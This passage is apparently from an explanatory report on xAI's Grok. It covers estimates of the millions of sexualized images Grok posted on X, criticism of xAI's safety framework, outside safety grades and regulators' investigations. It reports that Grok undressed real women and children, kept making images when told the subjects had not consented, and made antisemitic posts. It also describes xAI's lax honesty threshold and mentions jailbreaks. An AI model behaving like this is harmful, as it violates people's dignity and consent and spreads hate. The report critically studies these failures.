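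The second result is hard to reconcile with the leftward shift the Times found on social issues. But writing a biography is a different task from answering a survey, and xAI may give Grok different instructions for it. Vlahos and colleagues leave open whether the pattern comes from training or prompting, and they did not check the models' ratings against human ones. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) linked the biographies of 1,022 American politicians to their voting records in Congress. On average, Grokipedia's articles on Republicans were to the right of Wikipedia's, while its articles on Democrats showed no shift.

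### Counting the images

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, The Independent reported. Many users asked Grok's public account to undress women and children or put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and the account posted the results. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

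Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, to count the images that followed. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. At the peak it created nearly 600,000 images a day, according to a caption in *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, an Australian reprint of the article.

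The Times wrote that interest exploded when Musk shared the pictures. His posts must have helped, but the editing feature had existed for only the last two of the nine days before he shared them. The figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from his posts and how much from the new feature.

The reporters estimated how many of the images were sexual by running two AI models on 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women and the other judged whether they were sexual. The models were presumably Grounding DINO, which finds objects matching a written description, and OpenAI's moderation tool, since the article links to both. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the images, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million, were sexualized images of women.

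With a sample this large, sampling error is small. Mistakes by the models matter more, and the article does not give the error rate from the manual check. It also does not explain how the reporters chose the 525,000 images, and they applied a share based on seven days to all nine days. Still, their description of the estimate as conservative is plausible, because an image had to pass both models to count, so the total left out any that either model missed.

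### The Center's higher estimate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, published its own estimate the same day. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted from 29 December to 8 January, and classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualized. At that rate, Grok had posted about 3 million sexualized images, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the Center's exact figure as 3,002,712.

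The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, about half a percent, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000. Chance matters far more with so small a count. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice the square root of the count, here 20 images, or a fifth of the 101. The true number could therefore be from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the Center had judged every age correctly, which is hard from a picture.

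Accounts differ on how the Center sorted the images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the classification as AI-assisted, while a spokesperson for the Center called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both can be true if people checked the AI's labels, but it would help to know how many they checked.

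The Times's figure of 1.8 million is lower than the Center's 3 million mainly because the Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's figure for women was almost two million, according to the news site Newswav. The Center also covered two more days than the Times, but those days added only about 200,000 images of every kind.

The rest may come from definitions. The Center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Times did not specify what it counted as a sexual image.

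Neither organization measured consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would count as sexualized under the Center's definition. The Times nonetheless called the surge a "burst of nonconsensual images" and wrote that it surpassed collections on other websites, such as Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos at its peak in 2023. A bikini picture is hardly equivalent to a pornographic video, though. Victims' complaints leave no doubt that many of Grok's images were made without consent, but the counts don't show how many.

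Musk sued the Center in 2023, as Conger and colleagues noted, accusing it of illegally gathering the data behind its finding that hate speech on X had increased under his ownership. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the Times published its count. That history is a reason to check the Center's numbers. The Times reached a similar figure for women by a different method, which is a good check on at least that part.

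### X's restrictions

X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, according to the Times, or on 9 January, according to The Independent. The number of images then fell sharply. On 14 January X barred everyone from using the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. It declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. A day later, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on X.

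After the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website, where users could keep making sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cited reports that the app still undressed real people. Both counts exclude these private images because they cover only what Grok posted publicly on X.

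## Criticism of xAI's safety practices and the company's replies

Researchers at rival companies objected to xAI's safety work six months before the sexualized images set off government investigations in early 2026. They complained that xAI had unveiled Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts.

### The missing model card

Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies. Boaz Barak, who does similar work at OpenAI, said that even China's DeepSeek publishes such documents, according to Futurism. He joked that DeepSeek's R1 model at least sometimes requires a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a chatbot into bypassing its safeguards. He also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he thought amplified the emotional dependence some people already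 develop on chatbots.

Both men work for competitors, and the industry's record is uneven. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a document, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google took months to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Grok 4 was xAI's flagship, and xAI had not yet made a practice of publishing these documents, as OpenAI and Google had.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, but xAI had not released the results, so outsiders could not judge the tests.

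The New York Times focused on what Grok posted. The argument over documents took place mostly on X and reached other readers through outlets such as Fortune and Futurism.

### The safety framework

In August 2025 xAI published its first model card and a Risk Management Framework, which sets out its rules for testing models for serious dangers and acting on the results. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized both. The post comes from AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project tracking AI companies' safety work.

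The post's main example is xAI's rule on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its makers never intended. xAI would accept a model for release if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model will lie under pressure. xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

Stein-Perlman objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and he seems to be right. A model may lie because a prompt pushes it to, without having dangerous aims, and a model with dangerous aims could still do well on an honesty test. xAI had not replied to him when he republished the post a week after it first appeared.

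The company has since updated the framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, credited it with "some useful threat modeling". But they found no defined authority to make decisions, no body to advise on or audit them, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision whether to release a model. The lack of that procedure is a worse fault than a lax threshold, because without it even a strict threshold would not stop a release.

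### Outside grades

The July 2026 index gave xAI an F, with 0.65 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. The company came seventh of nine, ahead of DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had given xAI a D, with 1.17 points, and ranked it fourth of eight.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
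| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

xAI's grade fell in every area where it could still fall. The drop in rank is less telling, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December.

Seven outside experts assigned the grades, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could carry out AI research themselves. On current harms, reviewers cited the use of Grok to undress people, including minors.

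The index relies mostly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It sent every company a survey to fill some of the gaps. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, and returning it is one of the indicators. Some of the decline may therefore reflect xAI's failure to respond more than any change in its work. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms category, but xAI already had an F in that category, so they cannot explain the decline.

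The grades also predate xAI's newer model, Grok 4.5, whose release Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered that July.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, tested how well Grok and five other AI models detect and counter it. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes how people and AI models assessed more than 25,000 chats on 37 subtopics. Grok came last with 21 points. Anthropic's Claude scored 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49 and Meta's Llama 31, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*.

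The testing ran from August to October 2025, so Grok did badly even after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for the Hitler posts. But the league measured how well a chatbot recognizes and counters hateful material, and a low score doesn't show that a chatbot will volunteer such material, as Grok did in July. The overall score also combines bias against Jews, bias against Zionism and extremism in general, so people who disagree about where criticism of Israel becomes bias will disagree about some of the marks. Those disagreements are unlikely to explain the 59-point gap between Grok and Claude.

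### Inside the company

The institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They were judging from outside, and xAI passed up a chance to correct them when it didn't return the survey, which had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The New York Times reported in 2025 on staff turnover at the company, and The Washington Post described a push for more users before the image scandal. A company that is losing staff and pursuing more users has less attention for safety, though neither report proves that anyone neglected it.

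### Governments and the images

Musk responded to the image scandal by saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI answered press inquiries with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies".

Musk's position resembles safe harbor, the legal principle that protects a platform from liability for what its users post. That principle fits these images poorly because Grok made them at users' request and published them from its own account.

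Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Three days later it welcomed X's new restrictions on the Grok account but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The duties at issue apply to services where users share content with one another, such as X. The decision probably leaves images that people made privately in Grok's own app outside the case.

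In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok using their own accounts. They have not published the results as findings against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the official case page, records one problem: some accounts whose owners had not verified their age could still access pornography on X. X immediately fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

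On 14 October the regulator dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and let X respond. It promised another update by the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

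The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, crediting Reuters, that Grok still made sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Although the article is about the regulator, this line more likely describes tests by Reuters than an official finding, because the case page contains no such finding.

A second British regulator, which enforces data protection law, can act against xAI directly. On 3 February, ICO (2026) announced formal investigations of X and xAI over their handling of personal data. It does not appear to have published an outcome.

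India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images, then granted two more days. Tech Policy Press' *India cautiously locks horns with X over Grok undressing controversy* reports that X replied at length on 7 January, but the government found the reply short on specific enforcement and on plans for technical safeguards. Five days later, Sam (2026), in *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*, cited unnamed government officials, not X itself, as saying that X had admitted lapses, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Blocking posts does not stop Grok from making new images, though X also promised stronger safeguards.

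Malaysia temporarily restricted access to Grok. It lifted the restriction on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). X had confirmed that the required security measures were in place. The regulator did not describe the measures, as The Sun Malaysia pointed out, so outsiders cannot check whether they worked. The regulator said it would keep monitoring X's compliance.

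California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in mid-January. On 16 January he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

The headline of the Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) overstates the state's cease-and-desist letter, which is a demand backed by the threat of legal action. Only a court could have issued an order. The article also notes that Attorney General Bonta credited xAI for steps it had just taken. A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties also asked xAI to do more, as the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) reports.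 Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026) lists the California case as under investigation, with the letter of 16 January as its latest entry.

SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, warned investors in its filing for the stock market listing that these cases could lead to lawsuits and to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The filing also mentioned an Irish data protection inquiry that began in February. Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, reported that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. Companies routinely list possible risks in such filings, so the warning is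 not an admission of fault. The money set aside is stronger evidence that SpaceX took the cases seriously, although only part of it relates to Grok.

### The military contract

In July 2025, within a week of the Hitler posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The award shows that the posts did not disqualify xAI, but not that the department had special confidence in Grok, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling.

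The companies later took different positions on military use of their models. Anthropic lost its contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". xAI's looser limits lowered its score in a safety index, but they may be an advantage in selling to the military.

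### The case for xAI

xAI's defenders can fairly say that other companies have failed too, sometimes with graver results. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they say its chatbot encouraged, and a jury finding over children's safety cost Meta $375 million. No company in the 2026 index scored above a C+. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits, a retreat that is the main subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI is not on that list. But it also had no working link between its limits and its releases, and on the same scale OpenAI scored more than three times as high.

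xAI publishes its prompts, but it did not publish the old instructions that it blamed for the Hitler posts. Anthropic also publishes its prompts, along with a description of how its models are meant to behave.

Musk argues more broadly that rivals' caution makes their chatbots less truthful. Google's attempt to make Gemini's pictures more diverse lends this some support, because it produced historically false images. But less caution has not reliably made Grok more truthful. Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI's own framework would have allowed the release of a model that lied in almost half of its honesty tests. The argument also does not apply to the fake pictures of women in bikinis, which convey nothing true.
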